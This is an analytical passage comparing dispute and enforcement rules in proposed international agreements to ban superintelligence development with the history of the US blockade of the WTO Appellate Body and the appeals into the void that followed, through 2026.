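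The case might not get that far, because the agreement expressly requires consensus for challenge inspections. The United States could therefore refuse an inspection of its own data centre before anyone considered the evidence. It might also block a decision by staying away. The agreement sets no quorum, and it requires consensus "among members" rather than among members present. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement suggests that the Council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It could be neutral in a complaint by Brazil against Canada, but hardly in one against either of its own members.

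Russia, France and the United Kingdom would be in a very different position than under the September treaty. The United States and China could together find any of them in breach, and the accused state would have no vote. The Council may invite other parties to take part in its debates, but it need not invite the accused.

| Draft and attendance | Votes needed against the United States or China | Votes needed against Russia, France or the United Kingdom |
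|---|---|---|
| September treaty, all 15 present | 8 | 8 |
| September treaty, 10 present | 6 of those present, or 8 if the majority is of the whole Council | The same |
| November agreement, both members present | 2, including the accused state's own vote | 2 |
| November agreement, one member absent | Probably impossible | Probably impossible |

Barring the accused state from voting, as the council that governs civil aviation does with the parties to a case, would not fix either draft as written. In the September treaty, it would change nothing at full attendance, since a majority of the remaining 14 members is still eight. At a meeting of ten, it could reduce the votes needed from six to five. In the November agreement, it would replace the veto with something at least as bad, because excluding the United States would leave China as the only judge. The rule would work better if the Council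 expanded, as the drafters expect it might. But expansion would require an amendment because it changes the governance structure, and either founding member could block that too.

Under the November agreement, either the United States or China could also weaken the technical staff by leaving the post of Director-General vacant once a four-year term ended. In the September draft, the Council appoints the Director-General by a two-thirds majority, so if every member attends, the five permanent members would need at least one elected member to block an appointment.

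### Protective Actions

Article XII lets a party take necessary and proportionate Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that a state or another actor is violating, or is about to violate, the main restrictions in order to build superintelligence. These actions may include cyber attacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They should be a last resort, and except in an emergency, parties should first try other measures, such as economic sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

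The acting state doesn't need the Executive Council's permission and judges the evidence itself. When the operation begins, or as soon as security permits, it should publish a statement of what it is targeting, why, and under what conditions it will stop. The action must end when the treaty's agency certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed.

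The Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can apply the remedies in Article XI to the attacker. Under the September treaty, eight members could condemn an American strike, and the Council would have to report its review to the Conference of the Parties. Under the November agreement, the United States could veto the condemnation. Parties to that agreement also promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions. If the United States struck a party and blocked the review, that party would have to decide for itself whether the strike was measured.

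The veto causes even more trouble in a dispute between the two Council members. Suppose China believes that the United States is secretly training a banned system. China asks for an inspection, which the United States refuses, and then for a finding of breach, which the United States vetoes. China has exhausted the Article XI procedure, possibly in less than a week, but Article XII still allows it to attack without a ruling if it considers its evidence credible.

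If the accusation was false, the veto may also have hurt the United States, because an inspection could have cleared it. The chance to be cleared gives an innocent government a strong reason to let inspectors in, and is probably the best defence of the consensus rule. However, an innocent government might still refuse if the building also contained military secrets. The drafts require inspectors to protect sensitive information, but a defence ministry may not trust them to do it.

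Scher and colleagues accept that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" that it considers necessary for its security. They wrote the use of force into the text because they regard deterrence as central to the agreement and think written conditions might help prevent abuse. This reasonably answers the charge that Article XII invents a right to attack, since states already use force without such an article. It is also a good argument for a fast and credible ruling, because a government that expects one has more reason to wait before using force.

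Their precedents include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyber attack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. In each case the attackers were much stronger than the target, so these operations are a poor guide to what would happen if the United States or China attacked the other's data centres.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Both drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they say may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a training run is hard to describe as one. A new treaty cannot create a wider permission, because the Charter prevails over conflicting treaties under Article 103. Koplow (2016), in *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, asks whether a disarmament treaty could empower a veto-proof body to authorize military sanctions, and answers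 that the Charter's drafters guarded against this. The Council's recommendation might therefore give an attack political support, but it could not make an unlawful attack lawful.

The promise not to retaliate does not bind countries that never joined the treaty, even though Article XII allows action against them. They cannot complain under Article XI either, because it is open only to parties. A state can leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be a target of action after it leaves.

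### Judges with an interest in the result

The United States and China lead the world in AI and compete with each other, so neither is a disinterested judge of the other or of anyone trying to catch up. Under the November agreement, they pay the regular budget and can together amend the text for every party. Inspectors from both countries must approve in writing any training run above 10²² operations anywhere in the coalition. If a French laboratory planned a run of 10²³ operations to develop a medical system and the American inspector refused, France might suspect that the real motive was to protect an American company. France could complain under Article XI, but the complaint would go to a Council on which the United States has a veto.

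The agreement has a similar problem with whistleblowers. Its technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, but must also protect the identity of anyone who reports a violation. It is unclear how the body could do both if an American engineer reported a secret American training run. Retaliation against the engineer would be a breach, but the United States could block that finding too.

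The reply to these objections is that an agreement without either the United States or China would fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. MIRI also argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could make a ban effective even if some states did not join. On this view, the Council needs the countries with the most power over AI, and adding more judges would only slow it down. The drafters wanted to give each government enough assurance while taking away as little of its autonomy as possible.

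The reply establishes that the United States and China must take part, but not that each needs a veto over findings against itself. There is some evidence on both sides of that question.

Great powers have accepted majority decisions on compliance before. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 41-member Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to approve a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Under a consensus rule, any one of the three opponents could have blocked it. But Syria is not a great power, and governments that accept majority votes on chemical weapons might still refuse them on their largest data centres, because they probably consider AI far more important to their future strength.

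Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the drafters some support by arguing that signatories are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty. Even a council of experts with the power to judge when AI is safe enough to relax the limits could discourage states from joining. A council of 15 governments that decides by majority might worry them more, because eight hostile members could order an innocent state to give up its chips. Article XI sets no standard of proof for such an order and offers no appeal.

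But Finke also assumes that great powers would have few material reasons to obey such an agreement, and that a violation would mainly damage their reputation. If so, an official finding of breach is one of the few penalties that other governments could impose, and the November agreement lets the accused prevent it. The September treaty would at least allow the finding, though the damage to the accused would depend on whether other countries believed that the eight members had followed the evidence.

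MIRI argues that a common danger can outweigh rivalry. *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposed agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as that of the Soviet Union and the Western powers against Nazi Germany. If both governments feared superintelligence as much as those allies feared Germany, each would want the other inspected and would have good reason to accept inspections in return. The comparison works less well for disputes, because the allies were fighting an outside enemy, whereas the suspect in a dispute over a secret training run is a member. A complaint this serious would probably mean that one government had stopped fearing superintelligence, or that the other believed it had. The two rivals would then no longer have the shared fear that was supposed to make them acceptable as judges on the Council.

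A less demanding change would be to let the technical body establish the facts. It could publish how many chips its monitors found at a site and how many operations those chips ran, while the Council kept control of the penalties. The United States could then veto a penalty but could not block publication of the evidence. The November agreement instead lets either Council member veto the technical body's decisions. The September treaty goes part of the way, because if its agency determines that a declared training run violates the treaty, it must give every party enough information to judge the matter for itself. That duty covers only declared runs, so it would not help with a hidden data centre.

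## How the United States stopped the WTO Appellate Body

A treaty drafter who distrusts a council of rival governments can have independent judges decide disputes instead. The founders of the WTO did this in 1995, and for more than two decades no government could veto a ruling against itself. Then the United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the Appellate Body. An appeal needs three members, and from 11 December 2019 only one was left.

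### Firm rules for rulings, a veto over judges

The WTO's dispute system replaced that of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty under which panel reports were adopted only if no government objected, so the losing government could block them. The United States was among the governments that wanted to end this veto. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs American trade policy, wrote in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) that other governments had often frustrated American complaints by delaying cases and blocking reports.

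The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding sets out the new procedure. A panel examines the facts and the law and writes a report. The Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) adopts the report by negative consensus within 60 days, unless either side appeals. An appeal delays adoption until the Appellate Body has finished. The Appellate Body can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal conclusions, and the DSB then adopts the Appellate Body's report, also by negative consensus.

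Some negotiators expected appeals to be rare. Canada, for example, wanted appeals for reports "so fundamentally flawed" that governments should not accept them. But the parties appealed more than 60 per cent of panel reports, so appeals became a normal stage of a case.

The Appellate Body's seven members serve four-year terms, renewable once. They must be recognized experts in law and trade with no ties to any government. Three of them hear each case, in rotation. The DSB appoints members, and the negotiators kept the ordinary rule of positive consensus for these appointments. One government can therefore keep a seat empty, although it cannot block a ruling on its own.

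The Understanding says that "vacancies shall be filled as they arise", but it sets no deadline and gives nobody the power to act if WTO members cannot agree. The negotiators did provide a fallback for other appointments. If the two sides in a dispute cannot agree, the WTO's Director-General can choose the panel and the arbitrator who decides how long a losing state has to comply. According to *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* (Pan, 2025), the legal scholar Geraldo Vidigal studied the negotiating history and concluded that governments may simply not have noticed the gap.

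### From seven members to none

One of the first people to lose a seat in this way was an American, Jennifer Hillman. Her first term was due to end in December 2011, and the Obama administration opposed a second. Hillman eventually gave up, and the administration planned to propose somebody else, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *USTR Blocks Hillman's Bid For Second WTO Appellate Body Term*. The economist Gary Hufbauer, quoted in *More on Appellate Body Nominations* (2011), complained that the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) had given no explanation, and warned that people would suspect it wanted a judge "more attentive to US positions".

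Hufbauer also thought that the United States had never before refused a second term to its own appointee. Van den Bossche (2022), in *Is there a Future for the WTO Appellate Body*, dates the first American refusal to reappoint a member to 2007. As a former chair of the Appellate Body, Van den Bossche is hardly neutral but knows its history well. Cox, in *Vetoing WTO Appellate Body Judges' Reappointments*, adds the case of James Gathii, whom the United States blocked in 2013.

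In May 2016 the United States opposed a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, and this time it gave reasons, citing cases he had helped decide. According to *Application of the Judicial Trilemma to the WTO Dispute Settlement System*, it objected to rulings that interpreted WTO agreements when the case did not require it, reversed a panel on grounds unconnected to the appeal, or interpreted a country's domestic law.

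The other six members of the Appellate Body protested in a letter to the DSB's chair, warning that the refusal put governments' trust in the members' independence at risk (Kanth 2016, *AB members challenge US over reappointment of Seung Wha Chang*). A member who hopes for a second term has a reason to avoid offending any government that could refuse it. The WTO's rules keep individual opinions anonymous, but governments know which three members heard a case.

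No government openly supported the United States at the DSB meeting on 23 May, according to *US stands alone in vetoing reappointment of Chang to AB* (Raja, 2016). A month later, fifteen members, including Canada, the European Union, India and Mexico, issued a joint statement against the veto, as described in *WTO Members scold an isolated US over AB veto* (Raja, 2016). The veto still stood, because Chang's reappointment required positive consensus, which a single member could block.

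The Appellate Body survived the dispute. Its last two new members, Hyun Chong Kim of South Korea and Zhao Hong of China, took office on 1 December 2016 and brought it back to seven members.

From 2017 the United States blocked the selection of new Appellate Body members, whoever the candidates were. One member's term ended on 30 June that year, Kim left that summer to become South Korea's trade minister, and another member's term ended in December. Hillman warned in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle*, written after Kim left but before the December departure, that there was no agreed process for replacing members. In August 2018 the United States refused a second term to Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing, but said that it did not object to Servansing personally. Raja (2018) pointed out in *US blocks AB member Servansing's reappointment* that this refusal left only three members, the minimum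 needed to hear an appeal.

| Date | Event | Members in office afterwards | Members needed for an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2016 | Kim and Zhao take office | 7 | 3 |
| 30 June 2017 | A term ends | 6 | 3 |
| Summer 2017 | Kim resigns | 5 | 3 |
| December 2017 | A term ends | 4 | 3 |
| September 2018 | Servansing's first term ends | 3 | 3 |
| 10 December 2019 | Two terms end | 1 | 3 |
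| 30 November 2020 | Zhao's term ends | 0 | 3 |

With three members, the Appellate Body could still hear appeals, but it could no longer rotate cases, and a conflict of interest for any one member would have left too few for that appeal. The terms of Ujal Singh Bhatia of India and Thomas Graham of the United States ended on 10 December 2019, and the body could no longer hear new appeals, as the *American Journal of International Law* recorded in *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020). Thirteen appeals were then pending. According to Van den Bossche, the Appellate Body completed three under a rule that let members finish cases after their terms, and left the other ten undecided.

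The United States' veto over appointments did so much damage because of two other rules. First, Appellate Body members leave when their terms end, even if nobody has replaced them. If they had stayed until a successor arrived, the United States could have kept the same people in office for years, but only deaths and resignations would have emptied the Appellate Body. Second, an appeal suspends the panel's ruling, even when nobody can hear the appeal. With an exception for that situation, the WTO would have lost appeals but kept binding panel rulings. Without one, a government that loses before a panel can stop the ruling from ever taking effect by appealing to an empty tribunal.

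### The American complaints and the replies

USTR set out its case in February 2020, two months after the Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals. It argued that Americans should not have to obey rules made by "three individuals sitting in Geneva" without the agreement of the US government or Congress. Two provisions of the Dispute Settlement Understanding bar rulings from adding to or diminishing the rights and obligations in the WTO agreements. In USTR's view, the Appellate Body had been doing both for years.

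The complaint about deadlines is the easiest to check. An appeal should normally take 60 days and "in no case" more than 90. Until 2011, the Appellate Body asked the parties for consent when it needed to exceed that limit. USTR counted 101 appeals in that period, of which the Appellate Body finished 87 within 90 days and obtained consent to take longer in the other 14. After it stopped asking for consent, the average appeal grew from about 90 days to 133, leaving aside the very large disputes over aircraft subsidies, and none of those filed between May 2014 and February 2017 met the deadline. Delay matters in the WTO because a losing state has to change its conduct only for the future, so it can keep an illegal tariff for longer without any added penalty.

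Van den Bossche replies that governments were bringing more claims in each dispute, about more complicated measures, without providing enough staff and money to deal with them. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* also lists the lack of resources among the usual defences. USTR answers that only the members can change the deadline, however busy the Appellate Body is. USTR is right about the text, but its remedy was very odd for a complaint about delay, because never hearing an appeal is much worse than taking 133 days to decide it.

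The Understanding also has no rule on the effect of a late ruling. USTR claims that the losing state can credibly deny any duty to comply with it. If so, a losing state would benefit from every delay, including delays it caused by raising extra issues. An AI treaty with deadlines of hours or days would need to settle this in advance.

USTR's next complaint was that members went on working after their terms had ended. Rule 15, which the Appellate Body had written itself, let a departing member finish any appeal already assigned to them. Two four-year terms make eight years, but Van den Bossche gives the dates of his own service as 2009 to 2019. The Appellate Body also used the rule to keep Chang on a case after the DSB had failed to reappoint him. USTR argued that only the DSB can decide who is a member, and that former members had a financial incentive to work slowly because they drew a monthly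 payment and a daily fee until their last case ended.

Defenders of Rule 15 pointed out that the Understanding lets the Appellate Body draw up its own working procedures. China added that the rule protected the required rotation of members among cases. The rule also avoids replacing a judge halfway through a case, which may mean hearing the arguments again. Other international courts have similar rules, but governments usually agreed to them in the court's founding treaty. One sentence in the Understanding authorizing the practice would have removed the objection. Van den Bossche says the objection to Rule 15 was the only main complaint that the Bush and Obama administrations had not already made in some form, although USTR maintains that the United States had long considered the practice improper.

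The Understanding limits appeals to questions of law and leaves the facts to the panel. The two are hard to separate when a case depends on what a national law means, such as whether an American statute requires officials to impose a duty or merely allows it. USTR considers the meaning of a statute a fact, so it believes the panel's answer should be final. The Appellate Body treated meaning as a question of law and was willing to correct the panel. This could leave a government with a foreign tribunal's reading of its own statute and no chance to submit new evidence. USTR noted that several other WTO members shared its view.

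USTR also objected to what it called advisory opinions, in which the Appellate Body discussed points that it did not need to decide. The negotiators deserve some of the blame, because one article sets the aim of securing "a positive solution to a dispute", while another requires the Appellate Body to "address each of the issues raised" on appeal. Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández, a departing member, asked governments in 2018 to resolve the tension between the two. USTR thought there was no tension, because judges can address an issue by explaining that they need not decide it, as the Appellate Body had sometimes done.

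The Appellate Body's unnecessary remarks mattered more because it told panels to follow its earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" to depart from them. USTR objected that this phrase appears in no WTO agreement and that only the members, acting together, can adopt a binding interpretation. Otherwise, a mistake made in a case between two countries could bind a third. The argument for following earlier interpretations is that, under the Understanding, the system is meant to provide "security and predictability". A government deciding whether to change its law needs some idea of how the next panel will rule, which is hard to predict if each panel starts afresh.

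The rulings that angered the United States most were probably those on trade remedies, the extra duties that a country may impose on unfairly cheap or subsidized imports. Many of them concerned zeroing, a way of calculating the margin of dumping, which is the amount by which an export price falls below the price in the exporter's home market. Suppose a company charges $100 at home and makes two export sales, at $80 and $120. The average export price is $100, so on average there is no dumping. Under zeroing, officials count the first sale as dumped by $20 and the second as zero instead of minus $20. They then find $20 of dumping on $200 of exports, a margin of 10 per cent, and can impose a duty.

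The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. USTR insisted that governments had never agreed to prohibit it and that the Anti-Dumping Agreement requires judges to accept any permissible reading by national officials, even if they prefer another. Howse, a New York University law professor who is otherwise calm about the loss of the Appellate Body, agrees in his essay *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Body had ignored this rule.

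The United States also disagreed with the Appellate Body about Chinese state-owned companies. WTO rules restrict subsidies from a government or a "public body". The Appellate Body held that a state-owned company counts as a public body only if it has or exercises governmental authority. USTR wanted any company controlled by the government to count, which would cover far more Chinese companies and let the United States impose more duties on goods that benefit from their support.

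The United States was reacting to the number of cases it had lost. By early 2020 other members had filed 155 disputes against it, while no other member had faced even a hundred. USTR's report on the Appellate Body cited estimates that up to about 90 per cent of the disputes pursued against the United States ended in a finding of breach, and treated this as a sign of how much the Appellate Body's mistakes had harmed the country. A trade lawyer's reply, *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), called the report "sophomoric" and said the United States lost because it often breaks the rules. The rate of losses cannot settle the argument, because governments usually bring cases that they expect to win, which makes a high rate of findings against the defendant normal.

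Some other members, including Japan, Australia and Chile, sympathized with several of the American complaints. Three former heads of the GATT and WTO had warned as early as 2001 that governments were using litigation as a substitute for negotiation. The European Union replied that the answer was to strengthen negotiation "rather than chopping off" the dispute system. Van den Bossche writes that nearly all members agreed even legitimate complaints did not justify blocking appointments. A government that dislikes a line of rulings can propose an amendment or an authoritative interpretation of the agreement, but both need broad support, which the United States was unlikely to get for zeroing.

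The US argument has changed little since then. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the United States again called the limits on rulings vital to its sovereignty and said that filling the seats would restore the conditions that caused the problems. By November it was citing 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

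### The Walker draft

The most serious attempt to satisfy the United States began in December 2018, when the WTO's General Council, in which all members sit, asked David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, to look for a compromise. Walker consulted governments for ten months and presented a draft decision on 15 October 2019. Van den Bossche's summary shows how much of the American case it accepted:

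- The Appellate Body would have to finish within 90 days unless the parties agreed to more time.
- Departing members could finish an appeal only with the DSB's permission, and only if the hearing had already taken place.
- The meaning of a country's domestic law would count as a fact, outside the scope of an appeal.
- The Appellate Body could address only issues that the parties had raised, and only as far as the dispute required.
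- Rulings would not create precedent, although consistency would be "of significant value".
- Rulings could not add to or diminish members' rights and obligations.

By late November the draft also confirmed the treaty language that the United States had wanted in order to protect zeroing, according to South Centre's *Lights Go Out at the WTO's Appellate Body Despite Concessions Offered* (2019). Third World Network quoted unnamed trade envoys who feared that the draft's concessions could undermine the Appellate Body's independence. India still thanked Walker for the draft. In its Permanent Mission's *General Council Meeting* (2019), it said that the existing system was "not perfect" but had settled hundreds of cases and reduced unfair trade practices.

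The United States rejected the draft on the day Walker presented it, and again in December. It had made no proposal of its own, and reportedly sent only note-takers to the informal meetings. It objected that the existing text was already clear. It said members first had to explain why the Appellate Body had felt free to ignore that text, because judges who ignored the existing rules could also ignore new ones.

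This argument has merit, because much of Walker's draft repeated the Understanding's existing rules on deadlines, questions of law and the limits on rulings, and it included no consequence if the Appellate Body broke them again. Making late rulings void, or letting a large majority of members set aside an interpretation, would have addressed the objection more directly, but the United States did not ask for either. In June 2020 Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, reportedly told Congress that he would be content if the Appellate Body never came back and that GATT's non-binding system had been better. If he already held that view in 2019, no list of principles could have ended the blockade.

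Walker's draft did not change the rule on appointments, at least in the points Van den Bossche lists. Even if the United States had accepted the draft, the next government to dislike a ruling could have blocked appointments again.

### Why the members did not outvote the United States

The draft before the General Council in December 2019 could, on its face, have gone to a vote. *The Attack on the Appellate Body* (Charnovitz 2019) pointed out that its sponsors presented it under Article IX:1 of the agreement that established the WTO, which allows decisions by a majority of the votes cast. Several scholars wanted to use the same article to appoint judges.

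The General Council and the DSB consist of the same governments. The DSB needs consensus to appoint a judge, and the legal question is whether the same governments can make the appointment by majority vote when they meet as the General Council. Article IX:1 allows majority voting "unless otherwise provided", and a footnote requires the General Council to follow the consensus rule when it convenes as the DSB.

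Pan describes several arguments for a vote. Pieter Jan Kuijper relied on a clause that gives the WTO's founding agreement priority over the Dispute Settlement Understanding if the two conflict. Hillman, the former member whom the United States had refused in 2011, argued that an appointment is not a "decision" of the kind that needs consensus, and that members have a duty to fill vacancies. Ernst-Ulrich Petersmann argued that the other members were justified in bypassing the American obstruction because it breached the Understanding. Henry Gao took the footnote literally and concluded that the General Council needs consensus only when it meets as the DSB.

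Vidigal disagreed, arguing that the founding agreement makes majority voting subject to more specific rules, including the DSB's, so there is no conflict for the priority clause to resolve. Members may also have wanted the DSB's rule for a good reason, to keep anyone a member finds unacceptable off the Appellate Body. Vidigal also argued that one state's breach does not let the others change the rules on who judges it, citing the International Court of Justice's 1950 opinion on the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. Those governments had refused to appoint their representatives to the commissions that were to hear disputes. The court held that their refusal did not entitle the UN Secretary-General to complete the commissions in a way the treaties did not provide for.

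Pan tries to break the tie by treating the WTO agreement as the constitution of an organization. The International Court of Justice has said that the interpretation of such treaties should take account of what the organization needs to work. In 1950, for example, it allowed the UN General Assembly to take over supervision of South-West Africa after the League of Nations dissolved, although the UN Charter did not clearly provide for this. Pan concludes that a majority vote would be lawful, and that its legality would be more secure if three-quarters of the members supported it, the share needed to formally interpret the agreement.

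Three-quarters of the WTO's 166 members is 125. The group asking the DSB to start filling the seats has grown from 23 members in November 2017 to 132, which would be enough if they all voted to override the United States. But voting that way could have serious consequences for a government, unlike signing a request that the United States is certain to refuse.

Vidigal's reading of the text is stronger, and Pan's approach depends on how loosely judges would read it in an emergency. A dispute over the appointments would probably never reach an outside court. As Pan notes, it would most likely come before the restored Appellate Body, whose members would be ruling on their own right to sit.

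The political objections to appointing judges by vote were probably more important than the legal ones. WTO members have avoided voting since 1995, when they decided on Ecuador's accession and some waivers by postal ballot. Many small countries value consensus because it is their only veto, and a majority that appointed judges over American objections might later impose new trade rules over theirs. Hillman thought a vote would be lawful but called it an "ugly" solution, partly because the United States and others could refuse to recognize the new judges.

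Some governments also wanted reform of the Appellate Body and knew that American pressure helped them get it. If a vote filled all seven seats, members who liked the old system would no longer have a reason to negotiate. Pan therefore suggests filling fewer than seven, enough to hear cases but few enough to show that the repair is temporary.

Governments most feared what the United States might do next. It could boycott the new Appellate Body, leave the WTO, or disrupt the budget. The rules allow members to adopt a budget with two-thirds of the votes, if these include more than half of all members, but members have always adopted it by consensus, and the United States is the largest single contributor. Gao argued that the WTO would survive an American departure, and warned that members who refused to vote shared responsibility for the Appellate Body's end. Most governments apparently preferred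 to keep the United States in the WTO, even without a working Appellate Body.

### A policy of both parties

Waiting also seemed reasonable in 2019 because the United States would hold an election within a year, and a Democratic president might have lifted the general blockade that Donald Trump's administration had started. Members who hoped for this had forgotten or chosen to overlook that Barack Obama's administration had refused Hillman and Chang second terms. In *The US, the WTO, and the Appellate Body*, Garner-Knapp, Western and Lovat trace the paralysis back to those refusals.

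Obama's officials objected to individuals and then let the DSB appoint others, so the Appellate Body returned to full strength, whereas under Trump the United States blocked every appointment. But US dissatisfaction predated both presidencies and came from both parties. USTR's report cites a Senate committee's concern about overreach in 2002, a similar one in 2015, and a 2016 statement by six former Trade Representatives that called overreach a "serious and ongoing concern" for administrations of both parties. Both parties may have objected partly because trade remedies protect industries such as steel, whose workers they want to please.

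Joe Biden took office in January 2021, after the last member's term had ended, and his administration kept blocking appointments. When 121 members asked the DSB that year to start appointments, the United States replied that it still had "systemic concerns" and wanted fundamental reform first. Biden's officials later joined talks on reform, but in 2024 they questioned whether the WTO needed a standing Appellate Body. The second Trump administration has continued to refuse, and in November 2026 the United States turned down the request for the 102nd time.

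## WTO disputes without an appeals tribunal, 2020 to 2026

Most of the WTO's dispute procedure kept running after the Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019. Governments still hold consultations, panels still examine complaints, and the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) still adopts a panel's report if neither side appeals. But a government that loses can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. By blocking appointments, the United States in effect gave every WTO member, including those that didn't want it, the old GATT veto.

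### Appeals into the void

Trade lawyers call an appeal to the defunct Appellate Body an "appeal into the void". Suppose a panel upholds Country A's complaint about Country B's tariff. If B appeals before the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) adopts the panel's report, B never becomes legally obliged to remove the tariff. A cannot get permission to retaliate either, because the DSB grants it only against a state that has failed to carry out an adopted ruling. B can also truthfully say that it is using a right the treaty gives it.

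Appeals in 25 disputes were pending at the end of 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). An encyclopedia article, *Appellate Body*, puts the number at 32 by April 2025. Both totals probably include the ten appeals that the Appellate Body left undecided when it closed. If so, governments filed about 22 of the 32 knowing that nobody would hear them.

*Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, a research organization of developing countries, attributes more than half of the appeals filed with no tribunal to hear them to developing countries. It names China, the Dominican Republic, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Morocco, Pakistan, Panama, Thailand and Turkey. The United States and the European Union have also filed such appeals, bringing the total to at least twelve WTO members. The table gives minimum counts for five of them.

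| Appellant | Appeals since the Appellate Body stopped | Member of the MPIA, the substitute for appeals? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 7: tariffs on Chinese goods (2020), steel and aluminium duties (4 rulings, 2023), labelling of Hong Kong goods (2023), tax credits (2026) | No |
| India | At least 5: sugar subsidies (3 rulings, 2022), tariffs on electronics (2 rulings, 2023) | No |
| European Union | At least 2: duties on Russian goods (2020), duties on Indonesian steel (2025) | Yes |
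| China | At least 2: American duties on solar panels (2021), its own duties on American goods (2023) | Yes |
| Indonesia | At least 2: export limits on nickel ore (2022), its cross-appeal in the EU steel case (2025) | No |

China and the EU regularly speak in favour of restoring the Appellate Body, and both have explained why they filed appeals that it cannot hear. When China appealed in September 2023, it blamed the American blockade and said that its appeal would have to be shelved, Third World Network reported. According to *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026), the EU said that the panel in the steel case had made serious legal errors and that the EU would set out its arguments once an appeal could be heard.

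The EU also said that it had repeatedly offered Indonesia arbitration in place of an appeal. Indonesia had turned this down and had already appealed the nickel ruling into the void. Indonesia complained that the EU had made no such offer in the steel case. It is hard to judge who was right, but the quarrel illustrates why the practice spreads. A government that refuses on principle to appeal into the void will comply with rulings against it, while its opponents can go on ignoring rulings against them.

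The possibility of such an appeal also affects cases in which nobody files one. In April 2023, a panel ruled in favour of Taiwan (Chinese Taipei in the WTO) on India's technology tariffs. *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage* (Kanth, 2026) reports that three years later the two sides asked the DSB for a ninth delay before considering the ruling. China and Turkey have likewise put off considering a July 2026 ruling on electric vehicles until 17 December. These delays may lead to real settlements, but both sides in each dispute negotiate knowing that India or Turkey can block the ruling by appealing if the talks fail.

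### The American tax credits case

In February 2026, in case DS623, the United States again appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the appeal. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits to renewable energy projects, with a bonus for those that used only American steel and iron and a minimum share of American manufactured components. That share began at 40 per cent and was to reach 55 per cent for most projects. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on the use of domestic goods, and China filed a complaint in March 2024.

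As Naidu recounts, the United States did not dispute that the bonus broke those rules. Its only defence was an exception for measures that protect public morals. It argued that Americans regard certain unfair trading practices as immoral. The panel rejected this defence on 30 January 2026. American ministers and senators had promoted the law as a way to secure energy supplies and rebuild manufacturing, and had not mentioned morals. A project built with foreign steel could still collect the basic credit, which was hard to reconcile with the aim of discouraging immoral practices. The steel rule also excluded Japan, Canada and the EU, which the United States had not accused of any such practices.

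The United States appealed on 23 February. The next day it blocked, for the 95th time, the request to fill the Appellate Body's seats (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). It told the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) that the panel had missed a chance to deal with China's non-market policies.

Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, thought that the exceptions for conserving natural resources or protecting life would have been more plausible defences. He suspected that the Trump administration preferred to lose rather than defend Joe Biden's climate policy. Naidu concludes more broadly that the quality of a government's legal arguments hardly matters if it can keep the measure anyway. That is probably right for governments that can tolerate the embarrassment, and this administration faced little because it disliked the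 law it was defending.

The EU, a third party in the case, instead told the DSB that the case again proved the need for an appeal stage that could correct panels' legal interpretations, since the exceptions in GATT are the same for every member. The lack of an appeals tribunal is therefore a disadvantage even for governments that approve of a panel's result, because other panels may follow its reasoning and nobody can overrule it.

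### Brazil's complaint, step by step

Brazil's current case against the United States, DS646, is at an early stage, and the rules make it fairly easy to predict where it could stop. It concerns two duties that the United States imposed in July 2026 under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs on countries whose practices American officials judge unfair. One is a 25 per cent duty on Brazilian goods alone, imposed after an investigation of matters such as electronic payments, ethanol and illegal deforestation. The other, of 12.5 per cent, followed an investigation of forced labour in the trade of 60 economies. Brazil calculates that 16.5 per cent of its exports to the United States face both duties, a total of 37.5 per cent (冯, 2026, *巴西诉诸WTO挑战美国301条款，两项措施最高涉37.5%关税税率*).

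At the end of July, Brazil requested consultations with the United States over its additional duties. Xinhua's *Brazil initiates WTO dispute consultations over additional duties imposed by U.S* (2026) reported Brazil's argument that the duties break both GATT and the Dispute Settlement Understanding. The Understanding matters here because it requires members to bring grievances to the WTO rather than decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules and punish it. The two governments met on 25 September but did not reach an agreement.

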